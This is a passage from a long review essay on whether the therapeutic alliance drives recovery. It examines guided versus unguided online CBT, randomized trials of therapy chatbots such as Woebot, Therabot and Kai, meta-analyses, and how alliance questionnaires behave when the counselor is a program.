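- When a patient's alliance rating was one standard deviation above their own average, their symptoms at the next session were 0.065 standard deviations lower, after adjustment for their earlier symptoms.
- When a patient arrived with symptoms one standard deviation above their own average, their alliance rating at the end of that session was 0.148 standard deviations lower, after adjustment for their earlier alliance.

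Both effects were statistically significant, so neither explanation is enough on its own. The researchers describe an upward spiral in which a better alliance precedes fewer symptoms, which precede a better alliance. The effect of symptoms on the alliance looks more than twice as large. But it covers about 50 minutes, while the effect of the alliance on symptoms has to last about a week, so the difference in size doesn't show that one matters more.

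The alliance in any single session has a very small effect. If a patient's symptom score typically varies by 3 points from session to session, an unusually good alliance predicts a score about 0.2 points lower the next week. Small effects might add up over a course of therapy, but the analysis stops at session seven. The effect was weaker in patients with more severe symptoms and stronger in those whose alliance was good throughout. Because patients rated both the alliance and their own symptoms, something that changes from week to week, such as a new job or a quarrel at home, could still influence both ratings.

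A recent Swedish trial complicates the idea that clients improve because they feel they are in a good relationship. *Internet‐Based Acceptance and Commitment Therapy With Interoceptive Exposure for Panic Disorder* (Bäckman, Weineland and colleagues, 2025) compared 40 people who received an online treatment, with a therapist supporting them mainly in writing, with 39 people on a waiting list. The treatment teaches people to accept frightening sensations and to bring them on deliberately. It worked well (*d* = 0.92). Clients and therapists both rated the alliance every week, but only the therapists' ratings were associated with the outcome. Therapists may partly be rating whether clients do the exercises, in which case their ratings would partly measure effort. With only 40 treated clients, though, the trial could easily have missed a modest link between the clients' own ratings and the outcome.

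### What would count as proof

Psychotherapy researchers disagree about how far this evidence goes. In their 2018 paper, Flückiger and colleagues call the alliance a "moderate causal facilitative factor", meaning that it predicts later outcomes in studies that follow patients over time. They acknowledge that this is different from experimental proof. Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers (2019), in *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes*, set a higher standard. To accept something as a mechanism of therapy, they want evidence on five points:

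1. The factor changes before the symptoms do.
2. More of the factor produces more improvement, which researchers call a dose–response relationship.
3. No third variable is responsible for the change in both.
4. Experiments that deliberately change the factor support its role.
5. A strong theory explains how the factor brings about recovery.

They conclude that no factor, common or specific, currently meets these criteria. The alliance has its strongest support on the first criterion, since changes in it sometimes precede changes in symptoms. Observational studies can almost never satisfy the third, because there is always another variable that nobody measured. Experiments are scarce, and Wampold concedes that the theory is still underdeveloped.

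Specific techniques are no better supported than the alliance as an explanation of how therapy works. Cuijpers and colleagues describe a review of 35 studies that tested how therapies for depression work. About half found no evidence for the mechanism they examined. CBT is supposed to help by changing distorted thinking, and people who think less negatively after CBT are also less depressed. But other therapies and antidepressants change such thinking about as much on most measures. Less negative thinking may help cause recovery whatever the treatment, or it may be another symptom that fades as the depression lifts.

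No one knows what share of recovery comes from the relationship. Clinicians still cite a 1992 pie chart that attributes 30 percent of improvement to common factors and 15 percent to techniques, but Cuijpers and colleagues point out that its author based these numbers on impressions of the literature. They estimated that common factors account for about half of the improvement and techniques for about a sixth, but they don't trust that estimate either, because most of the underlying trials were weak.

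An experiment on the alliance would help most. Flückiger and colleagues consider this impossible, since nobody can ethically or sensibly assign patients to a poor relationship. Cuijpers and colleagues think it is difficult but feasible. Researchers could ask one group of therapists to keep the alliance steady and another to work actively on strengthening it. That seems feasible, because no patient would have to receive worse care than usual. The acupuncture trial by Kaptchuk and colleagues varied warmth in a similar way, though its patients had a bowel condition and received a sham treatment.

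### Treatment with little or no human contact

Researchers can also compare internet CBT with and without human support. Patients work through online lessons and exercises, usually over several weeks. In guided treatment, a therapist or trained helper also calls or writes to them regularly. Unguided treatment is the same kind of program without that support.

A small amount of contact seems to be enough for many people with depression. *Psychological Treatment of Depression in Primary Care* (2019) describes an analysis of 155 studies of CBT that found no significant difference between individual therapy, group therapy, therapy by phone and guided self-help. In guided self-help, the patient does most of the work alone, and the helper may do no more than send messages. If the benefit came mainly from hours spent with a caring person, individual therapy should have done clearly better.

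The effect of removing the helper altogether is less certain. In *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders*, Harrer, Miguel and colleagues (2025) combined 168 trials of 22,144 patients, all with a diagnosis confirmed in a clinical interview. The table gives the effect (*g*) compared with inactive control groups, mostly waiting lists, for the six disorders with enough trials of unguided treatment. The last column covers programs with no reported encouragement, not even automatic reminders.

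| Disorder | Guided | Unguided | Unguided, with no encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Insomnia | 1.05 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Social anxiety | 0.88 | 0.72 | Too few trials |
| Generalized anxiety | 0.80 | 0.79 (not significant) | Too few trials |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 0.77 | 0.59 | Too few trials |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.19 (not significant) | 0.19 |

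After adjusting for other differences between the trials, Harrer and colleagues found that unguided treatment was only 0.05 less effective than guided treatment, a difference that could easily be chance. This doesn't establish that human support adds almost nothing, because most of the trials tested only guided or only unguided treatment, so the comparison is largely between different programs with different patients.

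Trials that randomly assign people to a guided or unguided version of the same program are more informative and tend to show a larger gap. Harrer and colleagues identified two such trials for depression, in which the guided version did better by 0.27 and 0.48. For eating disorders, *Self‐Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders* (2025) pooled 12 direct comparisons and found an advantage of 0.26 for guided self-help (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.39). The results were unusually consistent across trials.

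Guided treatment does not have an advantage over unguided treatment in every trial, and the advantage may not last. *Self-directed Technology-Based Therapeutic Methods for Adult Patients Receiving Mental Health Services* (2021) describes one trial in which guided patients were less depressed than unguided patients after four months but not after twelve. In another trial, guidance made no significant difference to depression.

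The benefit of unguided treatment is also less certain than it appears from the table. When Harrer and colleagues counted only trials with a low risk of bias, they found no significant effect of unguided treatment for any of the disorders, though there were very few such trials. Waiting lists are also an easy comparison. Compared with usual care, the effect on depression fell to 0.38 for unguided treatment and 0.37 for guided treatment.

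Another meta-analysis, *Exploring the Role of Persuasive Design in Unguided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (2021), covered 34 trials for depression and found an effect of 0.31. Excluding the weakest trials and correcting for unpublished results lowered it to 0.22. An effect of 0.22 means the average user ends up less depressed than about 59 percent of the control group. That is a real benefit, but much smaller than the 0.72 in the table.

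"Unguided" treatment rarely means no human contact, which may explain part of the difference. Everyone in the trials Harrer and colleagues included had an interview to confirm the diagnosis, and many probably had contact with study staff later. For someone who has told nobody about their depression, an hour of careful questions from a clinician may be an important event.

### The Selfapy trial

One trial measured the alliance with and without a therapist among users of Selfapy, a German online program for depression, based on CBT, with six core modules and six optional ones. *Working alliance and its link to guidance in an internet-based intervention* (Haaf, Schefft and colleagues, 2024) analyzed data from 301 people who used the program for 12 weeks. Of these, 151 were randomly assigned to have a weekly phone call with a trainee psychotherapist, who discussed the week's topic and encouraged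 them to become more active. On average, they had eight calls of 22 minutes each. The other 150 used the program on their own but could ask questions in a chat about how to use it.

Both groups improved a great deal. On the Beck Depression Inventory, which runs from 0 to 63, the guided group's average fell from 30.1 to 16.6 and the unguided group's from 30.5 to 18.5. A control group hardly changed. The difference between the guided and unguided versions was small (*d* = 0.20) and not statistically significant, but the confidence interval, from −0.04 to 0.45, does not rule out a useful advantage for the guided version.

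Participants rated the alliance after 6 and 12 weeks with the short form of the Working Alliance Inventory, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Guided, week 6 | Unguided, week 6 | Guided, week 12 | Unguided, week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | 2.94 | 2.76 | 3.67 | 3.30 |
| Tasks | 2.38 | 2.36 | 3.43 | 3.16 |
| Goals | 2.65 | 2.63 | 3.52 | 3.23 |
| Total | 2.66 | 2.58 | 3.54 | 3.23 |

After six weeks and several phone calls, the guided group rated the alliance no higher than the unguided group, which had no therapist. By week 12, ratings had risen in both groups, and the guided group's were higher (*d* = 0.38). The groups differed most on the bond, but the unguided group still rated the bond higher than agreement on tasks or goals.

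It's unclear what the unguided group was rating. Everyone received the same questionnaire, with statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other", and instructions to evaluate the program as a whole. People without a therapist may have been thinking of the program, the staff who answered in the chat, or the person who interviewed them before the trial. The unguided group sent as many chat messages as the guided group, but theirs were about twice as long, so some people may have been looking for the contact they lacked.

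The alliance at week 6 did not predict improvement in either group. At week 12, a higher total alliance score correlated with greater improvement by that point in the guided group (*r* = 0.25). In the unguided group, that correlation was not significant (0.15), and only agreement on tasks correlated significantly with improvement (0.18). Three months after treatment ended, the total score's correlation with improvement was significant in both the guided group (0.25) and the unguided group (0.17). In the unguided group, agreement on tasks again had the strongest correlation (0.24), while the correlation for the bond was not significant (0.13). For people working alone, thinking that the exercises made sense seems to have mattered more than feeling respected or liked.

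People who rated the alliance highly at week 12 had completed more modules, with correlations of 0.28 in the guided group and 0.25 in the unguided group. But the calls didn't noticeably increase how much work people did. The guided group completed 9.4 of the 12 modules on average, and 86 percent finished the core course. The unguided group averaged 9.3 modules, and 83 percent finished the core course. The calls may have kept people in the study, since 12.6 percent of the guided group didn't complete the final questionnaires, compared with 22.7 percent of the unguided group.

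Haaf and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis to test whether guidance helped by improving the alliance. Guidance raised the alliance score at week 12 by 0.31 points. Each extra point of alliance predicted 1.92 points more improvement in depression at the follow-up three months later. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.59 points. A longer path, in which guidance improves the alliance and this leads people to complete more modules, added 0.15 points. Both indirect effects were statistically significant and remained so after the researchers adjusted for earlier improvement.

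These results are weak evidence that the alliance caused anything. Together the two effects come to less than one point on a 63-point scale, and guidance had no significant overall effect at follow-up for them to explain. The timing is also a problem, because participants rated the alliance at the end of the 12 weeks, after they had done the modules that a good alliance supposedly led them to complete. The rating might reflect a relationship that had formed earlier, but the week 6 ratings predicted neither improvement nor the number of modules completed. People who have finished a course and feel better may look back on it more warmly.

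The follow-up data are also limited, because 57.8 percent of participants had stopped answering by then and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores statistically. By those estimates, both groups had lost about half of their improvement, and the guided group had kept no more of it than the unguided group.

### What the human helper adds

In direct comparisons, a human helper usually adds about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations of improvement. If the standard deviation on the PHQ-9 is 5, that is 1 to 1.5 points. Most patients wouldn't notice a difference that small, but it could matter across a health system that treats thousands of people. A helper may also broaden the benefits. In *Efficacy of a brief online intervention in reducing excessive worry* (2025), guided and unguided versions both reduced anxiety substantially compared with a waiting list, but only the guided group also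 improved significantly in sleep and depression. However, the unguided group improved somewhat on those two measures as well, so the trial did not establish that the versions differed on them.

The gap between guided and unguided treatment fits Montemayor and colleagues' view of human contact, but helpers do things that don't obviously require caring. They remind people to do the next module, answer questions, and explain why an exercise is worth doing. Programs with no encouragement have weaker results, which suggests that reminders account for some of the gap, and a program can send reminders automatically.

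Having a helper available is also different from having a relationship with one. *Evaluation of the effectiveness of a 7-week minimal guided and unguided cognitive* (2025) reports a trial of a stress management app in which one group of students could message a coach. Only 60.5 percent did, mostly about technical or organizational matters, and the group as a whole did no better than students without a coach. Those students also had some support, since they received automatic weekly feedback.

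An AI counselor could do much of what these helpers do, and could discuss an exercise at any hour. But it may not be able to reproduce the effect of expecting a call from someone who has set aside the time and will notice if the work isn't done. None of these trials separates that effect from the effects of the reminders and explanations.

The gap may be wider outside research. Haaf and colleagues point out that trial participants go through screening and regular assessments, which give even the unguided group some personal contact. Someone who downloads the same program at home has no such contact, and nobody follows up if they stop using it.

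## Randomized trials of therapy chatbots

Unlike an online CBT course, which gives everyone the same lessons, a chatbot can respond to what a user says. To test whether chatbots reduce symptoms, researchers randomly assign some people to a chatbot and others to a comparison group. The comparison group may get nothing, an e-book, a different chatbot or a human therapist, and a trial's result is hard to interpret without knowing which.

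### Woebot and Therabot

In 2014, researchers in Manchester published a small trial of MYLO, a conversational problem-solving program. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* therefore isn't quite right to call the 2017 trial of Woebot the first randomized trial of a mental health chatbot, but Woebot's trial did become the model for many later ones. For *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) recruited 70 people aged 18 to 28 through a university community's social media site. For two weeks, 34 of them could have up to 20 scripted, CBT-based sessions with Woebot. The other 36 got an e-book about depression.

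Depression fell more in the Woebot group than in the e-book group, and *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* reports an effect size of 0.44. Anxiety did not differ between the groups. An e-book is a better comparison than nothing, since both groups received information. But everyone knew what they had received, and a new kind of chatbot is more exciting than an e-book. The trial lasted two weeks, which is too short to tell whether the excitement wears off. Darcy had also founded Woebot Labs, the company behind the program.

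The same review describes a later trial in which depression fell about as much after four weeks of Woebot as it did with a clinician-led CBT group. Researchers call this result noninferior, meaning the new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin. This result alone doesn't show that either treatment worked, because both groups might have improved as much without treatment.

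The best-known trial of a generative chatbot tested Therabot, which Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College developed and studied with the college's funding. They recruited 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks while the rest were on a waitlist. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot users improved more on all three kinds of symptoms. Their scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, fell by an average of 6.1 points, compared with 2.6 points for the waitlist group. The researchers estimated an effect size of about 0.85 for depression, which is large. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when a user seemed to be at risk or Therabot had said something inappropriate.

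The people on the waitlist received no treatment, but they improved more than 40 percent as much as the Therabot users did. Comparing only the users' scores before and after Therabot would therefore greatly overestimate its effect. The remaining difference of 3.5 points is still substantial, and it shows that having Therabot was better than waiting for it, but not which part of having it helped.

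### Comparisons with workbooks and with ChatGPT

Jessica McFadyen and colleagues at Limbic tested the company's app, Limbic Care, in a trial of 540 people with symptoms of anxiety or depression. For six weeks, one group had static CBT workbooks and the other had the app, where they could discuss CBT material with a generative chatbot. People used the chatbot more often and for longer than the workbooks, but symptoms fell by similar amounts in both groups.

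This result would be expected if CBT exercises produce most of the benefit, since both groups had them. It is also a reason not to treat heavy use as a sign of benefit. The chatbot could still be more useful outside research, where people who would never open a workbook might be willing to talk to an app.

Kuta and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared ChatMind, a chatbot built for therapy, with ordinary ChatGPT. ChatMind follows solution-focused brief therapy, in which the client describes a problem and what they hope for, then looks for a small step toward it. The 147 participants came from English-speaking countries, and none was in psychiatric treatment. Over three weeks, the researchers asked 44 participants to complete nine ChatMind sessions and 60 to have nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering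 them. The other 43 only filled in questionnaires.

PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind (*d* = 0.47) and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT (*d* = 0.44) than among the people who only filled in questionnaires. Both differences were below the roughly 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues take as the smallest change that matters to patients. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression questionnaire. PHQ-9 scores in the two chatbot groups differed by only 0.2 points (*d* = 0.03).

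This does not show that the two are equally good, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a moderate advantage for ChatMind (0.46) to a moderate advantage for ChatGPT (0.39). A trial with groups of 44 and 60 people can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.55 or more, even if nobody drops out. According to the paper's text, 92 of the 147 people completed the final questionnaire, but only 71 did, judging by one of its tables. Only 17 people in the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, compared with 38 in the ChatGPT group, perhaps partly because ChatMind required a promo code and had a more rigid format.

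Kuta helped develop ChatMind and worked for the company that owns it, but EU and university grants paid for the study and researchers outside the company analyzed the data. The company would presumably want ChatMind to beat ChatGPT, so this conflict of interest is not a good explanation for the lack of a difference between them.

The comparison with ChatGPT is better evidence about ChatMind's design than about the effects of a relationship. Both chatbots are friendly and respond to the user's problem, and ChatGPT often suggests therapeutic techniques without special instructions. The researchers had also told the ChatGPT group to talk to the chatbot as if it were an AI therapist. Whether the help came from the advice, the apparent sympathy or the expectation of improving, both groups could benefit equally, so even a much larger trial of this kind could find no difference between them.

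### The Kai trial

Kai is an app that chats with users over WhatsApp or iMessage. It combines generated conversation with exercises from CBT and several other therapies, and it remembers what users have told it. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 977 distressed students in Israel to Kai, group therapy or a waitlist for 12 weeks. The students' symptoms were mild on average, and the researchers excluded anyone who was acutely suicidal, in therapy or on psychiatric medication.

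| Average score | Kai | Group therapy | Waitlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7), at the start | 7.22 | 7.47 | 7.50 |
| Anxiety, after 12 weeks | 6.31 | 8.65 | 8.66 |
| Anxiety, three months later | 6.18 | 8.53 | 8.78 |
| Depression (PHQ-9), at the start | 7.64 | 8.15 | 7.91 |
| Depression, after 12 weeks | 6.72 | 7.88 | 8.90 |
| Depression, three months later | 6.52 | 8.04 | 8.75 |

Among students who used Kai, anxiety fell by 0.9 points in 12 weeks, a small change (*d* = 0.20). It rose by about 1.2 points in both the group therapy and waitlist groups. More than half of the resulting 2.1-point gap (about 0.43 standard deviations) came from the other students getting worse. The gap in depression between Kai and the waitlist was 1.9 points, and slightly more than half of it came from worsening on the waitlist. Kai did not reduce depression significantly more than group therapy by the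 paper's own standard. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress changed about equally in all three groups.

The waitlist group's worsening doesn't invalidate the result, because random assignment makes that group a good guide to what would have happened to the Kai users without treatment. Kai may have prevented a deterioration as well as produced a small improvement. Shoshani said in an HCPLive interview, *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, that the trial took place during a prolonged period of stress and uncertainty in Israel. She suggested that a weekly group may not have been enough for some students at such a time. Students in a calmer country, whose anxiety is not about to rise, may gain less than the 2.1-point gap suggests.

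Even the full gap is only about half of the 4-point change that clinicians usually consider meaningful on the GAD-7. Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told The Washington Times (2026) that it wasn't clear whether the students felt less depressed or anxious. Of the students who began the trial with a GAD-7 score of 10 or more, 57 percent of those using Kai fell below 10, compared with 10 percent in group therapy and 7 percent on the waitlist. This result looks more impressive, but it includes any student who dropped only from 10 to 9. For depression, the equivalent difference between the groups was no longer significant three months later.

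### Why beating group therapy says little here

News reports emphasized that Kai had reduced anxiety more than human therapists did. But anxiety rose as much in group therapy as on the waitlist, so this particular therapy apparently had no effect on it. The students in group therapy attended 10.3 of the 12 sessions on average, and 91 percent said the sessions were helpful. Feeling helped evidently doesn't guarantee fewer symptoms, so chatbot users may also say that a program helped them when their symptoms haven't improved.

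The group format may explain some of the failure. A licensed psychologist led weekly 90-minute sessions for about 20 students, so even if the psychologist had said nothing, each student would have had an average of four and a half minutes to talk. Kai's users spent an average of 82 minutes a week in conversations that were entirely about them, and could start one whenever they were anxious. Because the trial compared Kai with group therapy, it doesn't tell us how Kai would do against individual therapy.

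Kai's users also had some human support. Software screened their messages for signs of acute distress, and licensed clinicians reviewed flagged conversations and could contact the student. This may have directly affected only a few students, but any who knew about it could reasonably expect a person to step in if things got bad, which users of ordinary chatbots often can't.

### One trial or two?

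The Kai results appear in two papers that could easily be mistaken for reports of separate trials. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, reported on 995 students in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026. The paper on 977 students appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in July and doesn't cite the earlier one.

The *JAMA Network Open* and *npj Digital Medicine* papers almost certainly describe the same trial. They have the same eight authors, country, three groups, 12-week treatment and three-month follow-up. The *JAMA Network Open* paper dates the trial from April 1 to October 27, 2025, and the *npj Digital Medicine* paper says data collection began on April 10, 2025. In both, the average age is 23.1 with a standard deviation of 2.4, and 61 percent of Kai's users were still active in week 12. The differences in anxiety between Kai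 and the waitlist are nearly identical, at 2.15 and 2.08 points. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion and counted the papers as one study in their meta-analysis, *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*.

The second paper therefore does not replicate the first. The difference of 18 students is a minor puzzle, because each paper gives its total as the number of students the researchers randomized.

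The trial has other weaknesses. The researchers registered it on May 12, about a month after data collection began, though well before anyone had finished treatment. Students rated their own symptoms and knew which treatment they had received. The *npj Digital Medicine* paper has 12-week scores for every student, which is unusually complete given that 39 percent had stopped using the app by then. Three months later, 36 percent of the students were missing from the data.

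HCPLive identifies Shoshani as the chief psychologist of Kai.ai, the company that makes the app. As precautions, an assistant with no connection to the company carried out the randomization, and the analysts did not know which group was which. Independent researchers should still repeat the trial before anyone relies on its results.

*Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) also mentions that Kai's users became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy. That is a success if they no longer needed it, but if some still needed it and had come to think Kai was enough, the average symptom scores could hide harm to them.

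### Lonely and insecure students

Kai helped lonely students more than others. It reduced anxiety by an estimated 2.9 points among students with high loneliness and 1.1 among those with low loneliness. For depression, the estimated reductions were 2.1 and 1.2. Shoshani and colleagues also measured attachment, or how people tend to approach close relationships. Kai reduced anxiety more in students with high attachment anxiety, who fear rejection and want a lot of reassurance, than in those with little of it (2.6 points against 1.6). The differences were smaller between students who avoid closeness and those who don't (2.4 against 2.0), and between students with little support from others and those with more (2.7 against 2.1).

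Kai may have given lonely students some of the company they lacked, which would make its apparent relationship part of the treatment. But the loneliest students also used Kai about twice as much as the least lonely (124 minutes a week compared with 61), so they would have done more of its exercises. Group therapy also reduced anxiety more in lonely students, so they may respond better to help of any kind.

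The results for well-being are harder to explain in that way. Lonely students gained more well-being than other students from Kai, but less from group therapy. A student who feels like an outsider might find a private conversation, even with a program, easier than a room of 20 people. The paper doesn't report whether anyone became less lonely, which would be the most direct test of whether Kai provided company.

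### What the meta-analyses find

The results of meta-analyses depend on which comparisons they include. Two meta-analyses from 2026 report results by type of comparison group. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) included 29 trials in adults with at least mild symptoms. Shao and colleagues included only university students and could combine data from few of the trials they found. In the table, a positive effect size (*g*) favors the chatbot, and the number of comparisons is in parentheses.

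| Meta-analysis | Compared with | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Waitlist or no treatment | 0.49 (12) | 0.28 (12) |
| Gong and colleagues | "Active" control | 0.60 (15) | 0.18, not significant (13) |
| Shao and colleagues | Inactive or low-intensity control | 0.41 (3) | 0.44 (4) |
| Shao and colleagues | Another chatbot | −0.17, not significant (2) | −0.19, not significant (2) |

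In the analysis by Gong and colleagues, the effect on depression was, surprisingly, no smaller against active controls than against waitlists. One reason may be that "active" controls included other treatments, usual care, and activities that researchers devised only to take up participants' time. A chatbot that beat an e-book would count the same as one that beat a therapist. The difference in effect between the two kinds of control could also easily be due to chance.

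Shao and colleagues separately analyzed the trials in which both groups talked to a program. There were only two, and both compared MYLO with a version of ELIZA, Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s. MYLO did no better than ELIZA at reducing depression or anxiety. But the confidence interval for depression runs from a medium advantage for MYLO to a large one for ELIZA, so the trials are very weak evidence about whether either program works better. They are even weaker evidence about generative chatbots, because both programs follow rules.

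The evidence is weaker for anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined eight trials with 1,161 participants and found practically no effect on anxiety (0.03), compared with 0.40 for depression. *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* covered 15 trials and found no significant effect on generalized anxiety after correcting for unpublished results. Kai is an exception. It reduced anxiety more clearly than depression, although part of the difference came from rising anxiety in two comparison groups. The Kai trial is also one of only four behind the anxiety result of 0.44 in students, and probably has far more weight than the others.

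Averages for generative chatbots are particularly uncertain. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, combined 14 trials with 6,314 participants and found an effect of 0.30 on symptoms of all kinds. They estimated that the true effect in a new setting could range from −0.85 to 1.67, or from serious harm to a very large benefit. This suggests that generative chatbots are too varied to have a single effect.

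Zhang and colleagues also found larger effects for chatbots that mainly provide social interaction than for those that help with specific tasks. We would expect this if the apparent relationship matters. However, no one randomly assigned people to one kind or the other. The two kinds were tested in different trials, which may also have differed in their participants, outcomes and comparison groups.

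Chatbots' effects on depression probably shrink over time. In the analysis by Gong and colleagues, the effect was 0.55 at the end of treatment but 0.32 in the nine trials with a later follow-up. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low because of a high risk of bias, widely varying results and imprecise estimates. The most common source of bias was that participants knew which treatment they were getting. Also, 16 of the 29 trials analyzed only people who had completed them. People who find a chatbot useless are more likely to quit, so leaving them out can make the chatbot look more effective. But the four trials with a low risk of bias had the largest effect on depression (0.78), so poor methods don't obviously explain the benefit.

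These effects on depression are in the same range as those of unguided online programs, most of which don't converse. The averages give no reason to think that conversation adds a great deal, but they can't rule out a benefit, because the two sets of trials had different participants.

### Why a waitlist can't show what helped

Suppose a chatbot reduces depression by 0.4 standard deviations compared with a waitlist. The techniques it teaches could contribute to that difference, as could a feeling among users that someone understands them. The chatbot also gives users attention, gets them to think regularly about their mood, and gives them hope because they are finally receiving treatment. Being on the waitlist may widen the difference if it disappoints people or leads them to put off looking for other help because they know some is coming.

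The trial measures only the combined effect of the techniques and the apparent relationship. The techniques might account for all of the 0.4 and the apparent relationship for none of it, or the reverse, and the result would be the same. A larger waitlist trial would measure the total more precisely but not separate its parts. To separate them, researchers have to give the comparison group some of the same components, and the explanations that remain depend on which components they choose.

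| Chatbot compared with | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|
| Waitlist | Technique, apparent relationship, attention, hope, or the effects of waiting |
| E-book or workbook | Conversation, including any apparent relationship, or more frequent use |
| General-purpose chatbot | The therapeutic design of the purpose-built one |
| Human therapist | Almost anything, because person and program differ in so many ways |
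| The same chatbot with less warmth | Warmth, including any extra use it encourages |

Some trials have come close to separating the effects of therapeutic technique from those of conversation. Shao and colleagues list a Chinese trial that compared XiaoE, a CBT chatbot, with an e-book and a general chatbot. Depression fell most in the XiaoE group, which suggests that CBT content adds some benefit beyond chat alone. They also list a Japanese trial with a structured-treatment chatbot group and a chat-only group, but their meta-analysis used only the trial's comparison with a waitlist. Neither trial varied the chatbot's warmth while keeping the exercises the same.

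A trial with four groups could vary both the chatbot's warmth and whether it offers exercises. Two groups would get the same exercises, one from a warm chatbot and the other from a neutral one. The other two would talk to a warm or a neutral chatbot that offered no exercises. All participants would know that they were talking to a program, and the researchers would ask them how much improvement they expected, since a warm chatbot might also raise their hopes. The neutral chatbot would have to be polite and just as competent as the warm one, because otherwise the trial couldn't separate the effect of warmth from the effect of chatbot quality.

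Such a trial is feasible. A human helper adds about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations to the effect of an online program, so it would be reasonable to look for an effect of around 0.2 from warmth. Detecting that reliably takes about 800 people, half with a warm chatbot and half with a neutral one, which is fewer than Shoshani and colleagues recruited for Kai. Half of each group would get the exercises, so the same trial would also show whether the exercises matter. Testing whether warmth makes the exercises work better would take about four times as many people, if that effect were also 0.2.

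The trial would also need to record how much people used each version. If the warm chatbot reduced symptoms only by getting people to return and do more exercises, its warmth would help in the same way as a good reminder. If people who did the same amount of work still improved more with the warm version, that would be better evidence that feeling cared for helps in itself, although the people who choose to do that amount of work with each version may differ in other ways. Researchers could add a group in which therapists deliver the same exercises in the same text format, to test whether a person's warmth helps more than a program's.

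## What alliance questionnaires measure when the counselor is a chatbot

Trials of therapy chatbots have not isolated the effect of the apparent relationship, so most of the evidence that users form one comes from questionnaires. Dartmouth's announcement of the Therabot results, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), reports that users could trust and communicate with Therabot to a degree comparable to a mental health professional. The claim seems to rest largely on an average score of 3.59 out of 5 on the Working Alliance Inventory, which is close to what clients give human therapists. Several other chatbots have scored about the same or higher, but people can give the same score to very different relationships.

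### Replacing "therapist" with the program's name

Researchers usually adapt the inventory's 12-item short form by replacing the word "therapist" with the name of the program. Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021) did this for Woebot in *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, and Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) did it for Wysa in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*. Both chatbots used replies that people had written in advance. The table shortens eight of the statements and gives their average ratings.

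| Statement | Part of the alliance | Woebot | Wysa |
|---|---|---|---|
| We respect each other | Bond | 4.20 | 4.40 |
| The program likes me | Bond | 3.89 | 3.72 |
| The program appreciates me | Bond | 3.73 | 3.95 |
| The program cares about me even when it disapproves of what I do | Bond | 3.54 | 3.86 |
| We agree on what I should work on | Goals | 3.45 | 3.83 |
| We set goals together | Goals | 2.88 | 3.38 |
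| I am getting new ways of looking at my problem | Tasks | 2.93 | 3.23 |
| I am clearer about how I might change | Tasks | 2.53 | 2.92 |

Of the 12 statements, users of both apps agreed most with the one about mutual respect and least with the one about seeing how they might change. Many of them probably didn't mean literally that they were surer of a scripted program's respect than of its help in seeing what to do. A writer has vetted every line of such a program, so it will almost never insult anyone, and a user might choose 5 for respect and mean only that the program was polite.

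Messages from Wysa users show how differently people can think about the same program. One user told Wysa that it had no emotions and yet went out of its way to help others. Another called it "the only person that helps me". Both could have given Wysa top marks for caring, but their scores would not show that one was describing its behavior while the other may have felt that somebody was there.

The statement about disapproval is harder still to answer, because it assumes that the program sometimes disapproves of the user. A scale from 1 to 5 has no option for "this doesn't apply", so someone who thinks Woebot has no opinions about them must either choose a low number, which looks like a poor relationship, or answer as if it did have opinions.

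Both apps also presented the questions in the chat itself, so Woebot asked its users whether they thought it liked them. Clients would probably give higher ratings if their therapist read them the questionnaire aloud. But this can't fully explain the high scores, because users of another chatbot, Clare, filled in theirs on a separate survey website and rated it just as highly.

### The scores so far

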